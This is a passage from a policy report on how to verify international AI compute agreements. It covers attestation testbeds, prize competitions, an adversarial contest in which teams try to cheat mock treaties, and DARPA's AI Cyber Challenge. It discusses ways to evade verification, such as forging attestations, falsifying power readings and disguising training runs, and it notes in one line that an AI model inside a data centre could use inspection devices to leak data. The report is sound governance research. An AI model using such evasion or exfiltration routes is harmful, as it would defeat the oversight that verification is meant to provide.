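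Lucid's project tests whether a different combination of tools can verify claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model is loaded. One device starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings. A programmable network card limits and monitors traffic without keeping the contents. Another machine compares these signals with the prover's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. The red team will try to replace firmware, forge the chips' signed statements, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and break in physically.

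Over the project's 18 months, Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10%, and to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any traffic above an agreed limit. It also plans to fix every serious flaw that the red team finds. An error of 10% may be acceptable for a first prototype, but on a site with 100,000 chips it would be equivalent to the work of 10,000 chips. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

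Participants at the Berkeley workshop planned further demonstrations. Most agreed on a minimum version in which the prover declares its jobs and the verifier checks them using added devices and a cluster that can send out very little data. They thought small demonstrations using ordinary parts could be fairly representative of what a treaty would need, but they were still deciding who would build what. Amodo's and Lucid's projects are the announced projects closest to such demonstrations. As of early December 2026, neither company had published the results of an independent attack on a complete system.

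Lucid reports that Amodo's own review of the field found significant progress on methods for re-running jobs. According to the review, work on securing the machines that re-run them, confirming that taps are correctly installed, and physical security is behind schedule, and nobody has begun red-teaming a re-run system. All of this unfinished work needs access to hardware, which supports the Institute for Progress's claim about the bottleneck. It also needs locksmiths, network technicians and skilled attackers, so buying racks would not be enough.

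### Public programmes that might help

In July, the US government opened a testbed called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on previously unseen data. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping the data secret prevents developers from training on the test questions, which makes the scores more trustworthy.

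AITE measures how well a model performs, but a verifier wants to know what a set of chips did. Participants get no access to NIST's machines, so they cannot attach a tap, cut a cable or disguise a training run. AITE also relies on volunteers who want an accurate score. AITE would therefore be of little use to AIVEC, except as evidence that NIST can run a secure test with common rules.

Milton proposes testing verification methods in the UK's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres, and on public research computers. He cites mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Britain could begin similar exercises at a data centre without another country's agreement.

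A Growth Zone provides land and power, but a private company usually owns the machines. Ministers could make a trial of verification devices a condition of support, but a company might then build elsewhere. Starting with a few racks in a public research computer would be easier, but scientists would object if engineers rewired machines they were using, so the government should set aside racks for the trial. A Growth Zone would be more useful later, when a company is designing a new building and can leave space for taps and seals.

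The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by four senators from both parties, would require the Commerce and Energy departments to set up an AI testbed programme within a year of the bill becoming law. National laboratories, companies and others would test AI systems, giving priority to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The programme would end after seven years.

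The bill defines a testbed broadly enough to include a rack for testing network taps. But the programme is for evaluating AI systems, and the text does not mention checking how somebody uses computing power. The section on voluntary standards may give AIVEC a better opportunity, because it would allow NIST to address the physical infrastructure used to train and run AI. Senators who wanted a verification testbed could add a sentence stating that the programme covers one.

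Three other provisions would need attention:

- NIST would normally have to pay the national laboratories for the use of their machines, and could not spend the Energy Department's money. CAISI's small budget would not go far.
- Companies could decide which of the information they provide is confidential, and only they and NIST would see it. A lender might use this to keep a flaw in its chip secret, although it is unclear whether the rule would cover a flaw that somebody else discovered.
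- Organisations controlled by the governments of certain countries, including China, could not use CAISI's resources. Chinese government experts would therefore need another place to test the devices.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### A verifiable data centre

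A testbed can show that a tap works on one rack, but not that a whole data centre can operate with thousands of them. The Institute for Progress therefore wants AIVEC to co-ordinate a pilot data centre that is fully verifiable and can run the most advanced models at a reasonable cost. AIVEC's members would agree on one complete design, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. The Institute expects this to take a series of pilot projects.

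Some of the practical questions can only be answered by running a working site. For example, if 5% of chips fail each year, a site with 10,000 chips has to replace about ten a week. Each time, a technician opens an enclosure, and the verifier needs to know that nobody added a hidden cable. Real customers also send unpredictable requests at all hours, which could cause false alarms that never appeared in a controlled test. Running the site for a year would also show whether staff follow the rules when they are tired or in a hurry. Lucid expects the hardest parts of scaling up to be handling the number of devices and checking their installation.

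The pilot would still not prove that the system could stop a hostile state from cheating. The pilot's owners would want the system to work, whereas a hostile state that built its own data centre could hide things in the foundations. To test for this, attackers would need to prepare part of the building before the verification equipment arrived.

The Institute does not give a price for the pilot, but it cites the nearest comparison, RAND's estimate for a highly secure data centre for inference. RAND estimates $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a version large enough for business use. Even the proof of concept would cost more than an illustrative three-year verification budget of $33 million, so AIVEC should wait until a complete system has survived red-teaming on a few racks before it commits to a building. It could reduce the cost by equipping one hall of a data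 centre that a company already plans to build. Anthropic is an obvious company to ask, because it has publicly promised to develop a prototype that can prove which model produced an answer.

### Making a site both checkable and secure

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, the highest of which, Security Level 5 (SL-5), is meant to withstand the most capable states. The Institute for Progress recommends that the government build a separate site to SL-4 or SL-5 standards, because a data centre probably cannot be both fully verifiable and fully secure. Each device that lets a verifier inspect the site may also give a spy, a dishonest employee or an AI model running there a way to get data out.

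A very secure site encrypts the traffic between its machines, so a tap records only scrambled data. If the prover switches encryption off, an intruder can read the traffic too. Participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed ways around this. One possibility is for the tap to fingerprint the scrambled data and for the prover to give the sealed cluster the keys for sampled jobs. The cluster would then hold model weights as well as keys, and would need protection as strong as the main site's.

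Cankaya suggests making the taps safer by using circuits simple enough for both sides to physically inspect and by letting the prover monitor the output. At the AVID workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that cheaper mathematical proofs of correctness could remove many flaws from such devices. These measures would probably reduce the conflict a great deal for a few simple taps. They would help less with inspectors, spare parts and the sealed cluster, where people and complicated machines handle the secrets directly.

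The conflict is also less serious than it appears for ordinary commercial sites. The Institute notes that none of them is close to SL-5 today, so verification devices would not necessarily make them less secure. Seals and traffic monitoring could even help a company catch thieves. But owners of the most sensitive military sites may accept only cruder checks, such as counting chips or measuring power from outside.

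### Signs that a testbed is failing

A funder should look at how people use the testbed as well as at what it contains. The warning levels here are illustrative.

| Sign | Warning level | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated chips | The newest chip is two generations behind those in large data centres | Replace one rack and keep the old one for destructive tests |
| Idle racks | Teams use them for less than half the available weeks | Simplify the contracts, or spend the money on engineers |
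| Slow access | A team waits more than three months | Shorten bookings or add a cheaper server |
| Lenders forbid tampering | No team has opened a lent machine in a year | Return the machine and buy an older one |
| Nothing fails | Every device passes its first attack | Hire better attackers and give them more time |
| Missing results | A quarter of tests remain unpublished after six months | Stop further bookings by teams that have not reported |

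The field is small and some projects do not need a rack, so a $20 million cluster bought in the first year could easily sit idle while its chips went out of date. It would be safer to start small and buy more machines only when teams are waiting to use them.

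## Running a small prize for a well-defined problem

Researchers can work on some verification problems without their own server rack. For example, they can study how to tell training from inference using recordings of a data centre's power draw. The Institute for Progress proposes small prizes for such problems. A funder would publish an exact problem and pay whoever solves it, without providing money or hardware in advance. AIVEC and CAISI could run the prizes and choose the winners, as could a non-profit partner or a panel of experts.

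### When a prize is better than a grant

A prize is a good choice if the funder can state the goal exactly, several approaches look plausible, and entrants can afford to work without knowing whether they will be paid. If the goal is vague, entrants can't tell what to build and judges have to decide afterwards what counts as success. If only one team could do the work, a grant to that team is simpler.

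The Institute also expects prizes to make a problem more prestigious and attract new people, which would be valuable in such a small field. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from a US competition on non-addictive painkillers. One group that had never thought of applying its technology to opioids did well in the competition and set up a full opioid research programme. CSET counted 607 federal prize competitions between 2020 and 2025, so US agencies have plenty of experience with them. CSET regards prizes as a supplement to ordinary research funding.

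The cost of entering limits what a prize can achieve. If ten equally good teams compete for $1 million and one is certain to win, each team's expected winnings are $100,000, or about four months of one engineer's pay at the rate in the earlier budget. If the chance that any team meets the target is only 50%, the expected winnings fall to $50,000. A team might write good software for that money, but designing and manufacturing a custom chip usually costs millions of dollars.

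If every team spends what it expects to win, the ten teams together do $1 million of work, and much of it overlaps. The funder gets more than it pays for only when entrants have other reasons to take part, such as publicity or a product they want to sell. CSET found that competitions can attract strong entrants, including large companies, without offering large sums. It also lists rewards such as public recognition, authorship of papers and access to research facilities. A small verification team might value a few weeks on a testbed as much as cash.

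### Two candidate problems

The Institute suggests prizes for faster zero-knowledge proofs and for recognising computing workloads from power use and other readings. A zero-knowledge proof is cryptographic evidence that somebody did a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else. An AI company could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

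This problem suits a prize well because judges can measure time and memory, researchers have many competing methods, and a team can improve the software on ordinary machines. But the funder still has to choose the right goal. Suppose that proving a job takes 10,000 times as much computing as running it. Proving every job would be impractical, but if a verifier sampled 300 jobs a month, proving them would take as much computing as running 3 million jobs. At a site that runs 300 million similar jobs a month, that is 1% of the computing, within the 2% limit in the earlier example target.

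The more urgent question may therefore be whether anyone can prove, on a machine of reasonable size, that a very large model produced a single given answer. Organisers could offer a prize for doing this within one hour, using a named public model and a named server. The rules would also have to specify how closely the proved calculation must match the original, because these proofs normally use whole-number arithmetic and AI chips usually do not.

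Entrants need few resources to work on recognising workloads, but the goal is hard to define. The task may be trivial when nobody hides anything, so the Institute wants prizes to reward only entries that resist tampering and disguise. Nobody can list every possible disguise, but a small prize can still test entries against a fixed set, and the result will be valid only for that set.

The rules should also limit how much a disguise may slow down a training run. A company could probably hide a run from any power meter by training at 1% of normal speed, but it would gain very little. If the contest includes only disguised runs that keep at least half their normal speed, a successful classifier would show that a company has to give up more than half its speed to avoid detection, at least with the disguises tested.

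Most other verification work is poorly suited to prizes. For example, a sealed cluster for re-running jobs is better funded by a grant, because it is too expensive to build in the hope of winning a prize and both sides would want to inspect it during construction.

### What earlier prizes achieved

ZPrize, a series of contests that began in 2022, is the closest precedent for a zero-knowledge prize. VentureBeat reports that 22 companies, foundations and funds, most of them from the blockchain industry, offered $7 million for faster proofs. The organisers planned to compare entries with existing software and pay the most for the largest improvements. Winners had to publish their code, so competing sponsors could all use it. The chipmaker AMD helped teams get access to specialised hardware.

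Each ZPrize category had a narrow task. In one, ZPrize named the phone model it would test every entry on, supplied a program for measuring speed, and required entries to improve on a named existing program by at least 10%. It bought each team a phone or refunded the price. AIVEC could do the same if a problem required a cheap component, such as a power sensor.

The first ZPrize contest received 32 entries and awarded $4.415 million (Shakyawar, 2022, *ZPrize Awards $4.4M To Foster Zero-knowledge Proofs*). The winners listed include ZPrize's own baseline program, which suggests that no entry beat it in at least one category. The Institute for Progress reports average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category. According to Binance (2024), the second contest produced a 150-fold gain in a category for code that can run in a web browser. Such a large gain probably reflects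 a slow starting program as well as clever entries.

Some of this work has lasted. The Rollup's *ZPrize 2023 Announcement* (2023), from the organisers' newsletter, reports that the results became researchers' benchmark for later improvements. *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (2026), an independent paper, cites ZPrize's testing software and a code library from Yrrid Software, one of the winners.

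Most of the figures come from the organisers, and nobody has compared these algorithms with similar ones that had no prize. Some of the progress might have happened without the prize, since the sponsors wanted faster proofs for their own products. Entrants could therefore also hope for customers or jobs, which a verification prize could not promise to the same extent.

The gains were also mostly in building blocks rather than complete proofs. If one building block takes 80% of the time and becomes 11.3 times faster, the whole proof becomes only 3.7 times faster. In the illustration above, the cost of a proof would fall from 10,000 to about 2,700 times the cost of the job.

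zkSecurity's *ZPrize Came To An End! Who And How Did They Win $500,000?* describes the part of the second contest that involved a complete application. Five teams started with the same code and had seven months to produce the fastest proofs that 50 digital signatures were valid. The two leading entries each took about ten minutes on a laptop. One was simpler, but the other did well on much longer messages. The judges also considered the quality of the code and the explanation, and how easily an outsider could audit the program. They couldn't decide between the two and split the $500,000 equally.

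This outcome was reasonable, but it shows that a speed contest can end up being decided by opinion. Verification prizes should set a minimum standard for code that outsiders can audit, then rank the entries that meet it by speed alone. Judges also need to try to forge proofs of false answers, because a program can save time by leaving out a necessary check. Such flaws can survive in software that people already rely on. In November 2024, zkSecurity found a bug that could have let people create tokens without proper checks in Aleo, a blockchain that uses zero-knowledge proofs.

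There is stronger evidence from the annual competitions for farm machinery and other inventions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. For part of this period, the Society chose its prize categories by a fixed rotation, which helped separate the effect of a prize from the Society's tendency to choose subjects that were already fashionable. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) found that prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents, that medals had a larger effect than money, and that inventors were not simply switching from other work.

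That is encouraging for a funder with little prize money, but a medal could help a manufacturer sell machines to thousands of farmers. A verification prize would have a similar effect only if AI companies or governments paid attention to the winners. A promise that CAISI and UK AISI would test the winning program might therefore attract more teams than a slightly larger cash prize.

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) used observation, interviews and surveys to study a $10 million X Prize for very efficient cars. The main target was 100 miles per gallon or the equivalent in other energy, but the organisers also wanted cars that companies could manufacture and people would buy, so they needed rules on matters such as range, emissions and safety. Murray and colleagues found that defining the goal was much more complicated than economic theory assumed, that theory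 poorly explained what motivated the teams, and that researchers had neglected how prizes are governed. They studied only one contest, so their findings are more useful as a guide to running a prize than as evidence that prizes speed up innovation.

The Google Lunar X Prize shows what can happen when the prize money is too small for the task. In 2007 it offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition pictures. The organisers extended the deadline several times, but no team had launched a mission when it expired in March 2018. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, crashed on the Moon in 2019. Its mission cost about $100 million, five times the main prize, so even a winner would have needed other backers.

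Google lost little when the Google Lunar XPRIZE ended without a winner, because it kept the main prize money. The organisers had also paid more than $5 million for intermediate achievements, such as tests of landing systems, and some teams carried on as companies. But a government that needs a tool by a certain date could lose a decade waiting for a prize that nobody wins. A verification prize should have a firm deadline, smaller awards for partial success, and a plan to switch to grants if nobody comes close.

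### Scoring a classifier

Suppose AIVEC offers a prize for a program that sorts ten-minute windows of power, temperature and chip-use readings into permitted inference and forbidden training. A week contains about 1,000 windows. If ten of them contain forbidden training, a program that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other windows raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and about 20 false ones. The table compares this program with two others.

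| Program | True alarms | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 98.0% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 99.9% |

Accuracy, the share of windows that a program labels correctly, is a bad score for this contest because a program that flags nothing would beat one that catches nearly every violation.

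Whether 20 false alarms a week are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A flag that is wrong two times in three can't justify an accusation, but it would be very useful for choosing which jobs to re-run. Checking the 29 or so flagged windows would expose nine or ten violations, whereas checking 29 at random would usually expose none. The rules could set a limit on false alarms that suits the intended use, reject any entry that exceeds it, and rank the others by the share of violations they catch.

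The test also has to be large enough to separate good entries from lucky ones. With ten violations, a program that catches 90% of them in the long run has a 35% chance of catching all ten. With 400 violations, the organisers could usually tell a 90% program from a 95% one. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more data. To show with 95% confidence that a program's rate is below 0.1%, the organisers would have to run it on about 3,000 innocent windows without a false alarm.

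Recording 3,400 windows would occupy one rack for about 24 days, so even a prize that gives entrants no hardware needs time on a testbed. The windows should come from many separate jobs, because a hundred windows from one job are almost the same test repeated. The test set would contain a far higher share of violations than a normal week, so the organisers would have to recalculate the number of alarms for a realistic share, as the table does.

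### From hidden data to payment

The organisers would publish one set of labelled recordings for practice and keep the test set secret. Teams that could try the secret set repeatedly would tune their programs to it, so each team should get only one final attempt. Teams would submit their programs, and the organisers would run them on a machine with no outside connection. NIST has relevant experience from its AITE programme. At least one disguise and one type of chip should appear only in the secret set, so that a program can't win by memorising the practice recordings.

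Recordings of public models on a testbed would be less realistic than recordings of real customers' jobs, but they would avoid the risk of revealing private information. Netflix removed customers' names from the data for its $1 million contest to predict film ratings, which ended in 2009. Researchers still identified some of the customers, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

Since entrants need little equipment, an illustrative purse of $500,000 might be enough, with $300,000 for the best entry and $100,000 for each of the next two. If ten equally strong teams entered and at least three met the minimum standard, each team's expected winnings would be $50,000. Paying for several good entries would also give AIVEC different methods to combine, which is useful because another program may detect a disguise that one program misses.

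If the score is a number, the judges mainly need to confirm the results and check that programs obey the rules. The judges should have no connection to the entrants, and the rules should specify in advance how to handle a tie. Good entries can realistically tie. The Rollup's *Newsletter #7* (2023) reports that two teams shared first place in a category of the 2022 ZPrize, each with more than twice the baseline speed.

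Entrants could keep ownership of their inventions but agree to publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use it. Publication is riskier for a classifier than it was for ZPrize's proof programs, which stay fast even after everyone has read them. A cheat with a copy of a classifier can keep adjusting a disguise until the classifier no longer detects it. Keeping the code secret would be a weak defence, because a state is unlikely to accept accusations based on software it can't inspect, and its spies might steal a copy anyway.

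AIVEC should therefore publish the winning programs and test them again. It could pay 60% of each award when it announces the results and the rest six months later, if an updated program passes a test with new disguises designed by people with access to the published code. The delay would also give the winners a reason to maintain their programs after the contest.

### US prize law

If CAISI ran the prize, it would probably rely on 15 U.S.C. § 3719, the main federal law on prize competitions. The law lets the head of any federal agency offer prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. CAISI is a centre within NIST, so it would need approval from more senior officials. Awarding more than $1 million in a competition requires the agency head's approval, and offering more than $50 million requires 30 days' notice to Congress.

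The agency can pay a company, a non-profit, or a state or local government to run the competition. Congress widened this list in 2017, and the Institute for Progress quotes an older version of the law that mentioned only non-profits. The agency must publish the competition's subject, the entry rules, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner.

Private donors may pay for the prize money and the running costs. The agency cannot announce the prize until it has the full amount or a written commitment for it. The law also forbids the agency to give "any special consideration" to anyone in return for a donation. An AI company could therefore contribute to a prize, but CAISI could not favour the company's team in return or, presumably, give it early access to the test data.

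Judges may come from outside government, but they can't work for an entrant or have a financial interest in one. Panels that judge prizes are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so they avoid one of the legal difficulties AIVEC would face as an adviser to government. The exemption would not cover a panel that also recommended policy.

The government can acquire rights in an entrant's invention only with the entrant's written consent, although it may negotiate a licence. Any requirement that winners publish their code should therefore be in the entry agreement. Entrants must have insurance or show that they could pay for any damage, unless the agency waives this. A waiver would be sensible for a software prize, since small teams and students may not have insurance.

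The limits on who can win are a bigger problem. A private organisation can win cash only if it is incorporated and has its main place of business in the United States. Individuals, including members of a group, must be US citizens or permanent residents. Federal employees cannot win for work they do as part of their jobs.

These rules would exclude Amodo because it is British. They could also exclude teams like the winners of earlier contests. Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) reports that its researchers won $550,000 in ZPrize, and PolyU (2024) describes another win in the next contest. With so few specialists in the field, a prize that excludes foreign teams may miss the best entry. Excluding them would also make it harder to persuade other governments that the result is more than an American product.

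The restriction applies only to cash purses, which the law has distinguished from other awards since 2017, so a foreign team could apparently receive recognition or time on a testbed. A private non-profit could also run the prize itself and pay foreign winners, because § 3719 covers only competitions by federal agencies. It would still have to obey sanctions and export controls, and its prize would have less prestige than an official one.

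Governments could also run matching prizes. In 2022 and 2023, the United States and Britain held joint challenges to develop ways of training AI models on sensitive data without exposing it. According to CSIAC, a US information service on cybersecurity, NIST and the National Science Foundation funded and ran the American side. The White House (2023) puts the combined prize money at $1.6 million and reports that red-team attacks determined the final winners. CAISI and UK AISI could publish the same classifier problem and use the same hidden data, and each could pay the teams that its own law allows it to pay.

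### A Senate bill on AI prizes

Congress is considering a larger programme of AI prizes. The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would give the National Science Foundation a year to set one up under § 3719. The Foundation would choose measurable challenges from 16 fields, including national security, cybersecurity, and the safety and transparency of AI. At least one competition would have to be about cancer and pay each winner at least $10 million.

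The fields listed in the bill are broad enough to cover checking how companies use computing power, though the bill does not mention it. The Foundation would also have to ask the public for ideas, so verification researchers could propose a problem.

For each challenge, the Foundation would have to publish a specific problem, clear targets, measures of success and the method for testing entries. It could publish the method and keep the data hidden. These are good rules, and they would make it harder to add new criteria after entries arrived.

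The minimum award is less suitable. Outside the cancer challenge, every winner would have to receive at least $1 million in cash, so the organisers could not offer the $500,000 classifier prize described above, and a two-way tie would cost at least $2 million. The bill keeps the existing limits on foreign winners and provides no funding. The Foundation could accept donations but could not consider them when choosing winners.

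Three senators, from both parties, introduced the bill in February 2026. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 9 February (BillTrack50, 2026), the same day that members of the House introduced a matching bill, the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. A founder has no reason to wait for them, because NIST can already run a verification prize under existing law and a private non-profit needs no new law to run one.

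## Running a contest in which teams try to cheat

The organisers of a small prize have to invent every disguise that the entries will face, but a government that wanted to break an agreement would invent its own after studying the equipment meant to detect violations. A tool could therefore score well on recorded data and still fail once a government tried to defeat it. For this reason, the Institute for Progress also proposes an adversarial grand challenge, in which teams would run real AI clusters under mock agreements and could earn money by breaking them undetected.

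### How the grand challenge would work

The contest would have seven steps:

1. AIVEC asks AI companies and governments which agreements they might want in future.
2. It invites teams, which could come from national AI institutes, AI companies or elsewhere.
3. Each team submits a design for a verification system. Judges and outside experts look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best designs.
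4. Companies lend the hardware for several small clusters, possibly with money from donors.
5. Each chosen team gets full control of one cluster, which draws less than 1 megawatt, and a budget for developing devices. It runs real training or inference.
6. The teams work under a series of mock agreements based on the answers from step 1.
7. AIVEC pays teams that break an agreement without getting caught, and teams that prove another team broke one.

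The paper review can expose problems that a live contest would probably miss. For example, a system might fail if somebody blackmailed one employee, or if a supplier had altered the hardware.

The Institute's example agreements would test different tools. A rule that allows inference but forbids pre-training requires a way to tell the two workloads apart. A ban on running a particular model, or small variations of it, requires proof of which model is running, and the teams would have to define how much the weights must change before they count as a new model. A ban on answering questions about making viruses more dangerous is harder to check, because the verifier has to learn what users asked without reading their messages. The first two would be sensible starting points because they are closest to existing prototypes.

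Teams could install any device on their own clusters but would need a rival's consent to install one on the rival's clusters. A team that planned to cheat could refuse, so each mock agreement should list the devices and inspections that every team must accept, as a real treaty would.

The 1-megawatt limit allows each team up to eight racks, or about $24 million of hardware at the price given earlier. One rack per team could be enough for a first contest, which would cost $12 million for four teams.

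The judges also have to know which teams cheated, and the Institute does not explain how they would find out. Each team could give the judges a sealed plan before every round, stating whether and how it will cheat, and keep full records for the judges to inspect afterwards. This would prevent teams from collecting prizes for cheating they only claimed to have done. The Institute suggests CAISI and UK AISI as possible contestants, although CAISI could not fairly enter a contest that it judged.

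According to the Institute, Lucid Computing and others are developing this idea. Lucid's public plan is for the testbed described earlier, which has one operator and one red team, so nobody has to decide whether to accuse a rival. A contest could still reuse parts of the plan. Lucid has asked companies, governments and security researchers which claims it should attack first, and it intends to publish its red-team methods and a standard format for job records. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of rules, prize money or a start date for a contest.

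### When it pays to accuse

Suppose that proof of cheating pays $500,000 and a false accusation costs the accuser $250,000. All the sums in this example are illustrative. If a team believes there is a probability *p* that a rival cheated, an accusation earns it on average

*p* × $500,000 − (1 − *p*) × $250,000.

This is positive only if *p* is above one third. In general, if a correct accusation earns *R* and a false one loses *L*, a team gains on average by accusing when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *R*).

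A team's confidence that a rival cheated depends on the team's tools. Suppose each rival cheats in a quarter of the rounds, and the team uses the spot check from the earlier example, which raises an alarm in 95% of dishonest months and 26% of honest ones. After an alarm, the probability that the rival cheated is (0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.26), or about 55%. Without an alarm, it is about 2%.

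| Cost of a false accusation | Accuse if cheating is more likely than | After an alarm (55%) | Without an alarm (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1% | Accuse | Accuse |
| $250,000 | 33% | Accuse | Stay silent |
| $2 million | 80% | Stay silent | Stay silent |

The lowest penalty for a false accusation would lead teams to accuse everybody in every round, so the judges would learn nothing about the tools, while the highest would keep a team silent even when it was probably right.

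The $2 million penalty would make more sense once the tools improved. If only 1% of honest months raised an alarm, an alarm would make cheating about 97% likely. Under that penalty, only teams with this better check would accuse after an alarm. AIVEC could therefore start with a threshold of one third and raise it in later rounds, towards the confidence a government would want before accusing another.

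The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the reward. Keeping the $250,000 penalty and cutting the reward to $62,500 would also set it at 80%, at lower cost, but teams would have less reason to investigate. The organisers must also be able to collect the penalty. If they deduct it from a team's earlier winnings, a team with only $50,000 left can expect to gain by making any accusation it thinks has more than a 9% chance of being right.

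AIVEC could instead ask each team for the probability that each rival cheated, and deduct money in proportion to the square of the error. A team that believes 60% and reports 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24. If it reports 100% instead, the expected squared error is 0.40. Under this rule, a team always does best on average by reporting what it believes. But the rule doesn't reward a team for finding evidence that would convince anyone else, so AIVEC would still have to pay separately for proof.

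The size of the prizes and penalties also affects whether teams cheat. If undetected cheating pays $500,000 and getting caught costs $250,000, cheating is worthwhile only while the chance of detection is below two thirds. Good detection tools would deter teams from cheating, and the contest would no longer test the tools. AIVEC could avoid this by drawing lots in each round to decide which teams must try to cheat. That would also guarantee some honest rounds, which the judges need to count false alarms.

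### Teams that share the purse

Two teams could earn more by working together to stage a catch, in which one cheats clumsily and tells the other where to look. The second team collects $500,000 and the first pays a $250,000 fine, leaving them a profit of $250,000 to share. AIVEC could remove that profit by raising the fine for proven cheating to $500,000.

Stopping a team from keeping quiet is harder. A team that discovers its partner's cheating could say nothing and take half of the $500,000 that the partner receives for cheating undetected. With the higher fine, reporting the cheating would earn the pair nothing. To make reporting more profitable than silence, AIVEC would have to set the reward above the fine by more than the prize for undetected cheating, but this would make staged catches profitable again. As long as undetected cheating earns a prize, no combination of prize, reward and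 fine prevents both schemes.

The solution has to involve people outside the pair. If every team can examine the evidence from every cluster, two colluding teams would have to bribe all the others to stay silent. AIVEC could also hire an examiner to look for cheating, on a fixed salary and with no share in the prizes. Teams should declare their financial ties and forfeit all their winnings if the judges find a side deal. A national AI institute would probably be less likely to collude than a small company, because its reputation is worth more to it than the prize money.

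### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

There is no public record of a verification contest like this, so the best evidence comes from computer security. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built automatic systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and each received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists final prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, with another $1.4 million for putting the systems to use in real software. Together, these awards total $23.9 million.

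The fullest account is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest, so they are not impartial, but they had access to the complete competition database. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software.

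Together, the teams found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 during the final, including $82,000 on language models, and each successful task cost about $152. That is cheap, but it leaves out the prizes and two years of development.

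Zhang and colleagues report these scores:

| Team | Points lost for inaccuracy | Final score | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 0.4 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 0.6 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 16.3 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | 13.5 | 153.7 | None |
| Shellphish | 0.1 | 135.9 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 0.3 | 105.0 | None |
| Lacrosse | 1.1 | 9.6 | None |

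Theori's penalty, mostly for bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks, kept it out of second place and cost it $1.5 million. A penalty can therefore change the result of a contest, but this one did not stop two of the seven teams from submitting far more wrong repairs than right ones.

Differences in reliability caused most of the gap between the scores. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems that came second and third. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using ordinary methods would have finished in the top three if it had kept working. A verification contest could likewise award the prize to a team because its network tap stayed on all month. Reliability is valuable in a real data centre, but funders should not assume that the winner also has the best method. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping detailed records of why systems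 fail and entering a standard system, run by the organisers, for comparison.

Judging was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler repair programs and asked experts to examine the repairs that had passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38% of one program's repairs and 46% of the other's. For the two highest-scoring teams in the contest, 16% and 21% of repairs were wrong. AIVEC should therefore pay experts to examine any claimed proof of cheating, even if it passes an automatic test. Organisers can make mistakes too. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, which raised the teams' success rate from 77% to 86%.

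One change DARPA made between the semifinal and the final would be worth copying. In the semifinal, a team got credit for repairing a flaw only if it had demonstrated that flaw itself, which was unfair to teams that were better at repairs. In the final, DARPA tested each repair against the evidence from all the teams. AIVEC could likewise test each detection tool on recordings of every team's cheating, so that a team's result would depend less on which opponent it faced.

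These lessons are about running a difficult contest. They offer little evidence of how teams behave when they can profit from cheating one another, because the finalists worked side by side on flaws that the organisers had planted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that teams in a future contest could attack their competitors' repairs, which would be closer to what the Institute for Progress has in mind.

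All seven teams published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months later the systems were still largely unusable by anyone else. They all depended on the contest's cloud computing, which the organisers had shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues built a framework that can run such systems on a single computer, adapted the winning system to it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects.

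Use has grown since then. OpenSSF, an open-source security group within the Linux Foundation, has taken over the framework and reports that Team Atlanta has found 25 vulnerabilities with it. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system. The team says FuzzingBrain has found 62 new flaws in 26 projects, and that the projects' maintainers have confirmed 43 of them. AIVEC could avoid some of the delay by withholding part of each prize until a device works on somebody else's machines.

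### How SIKE failed

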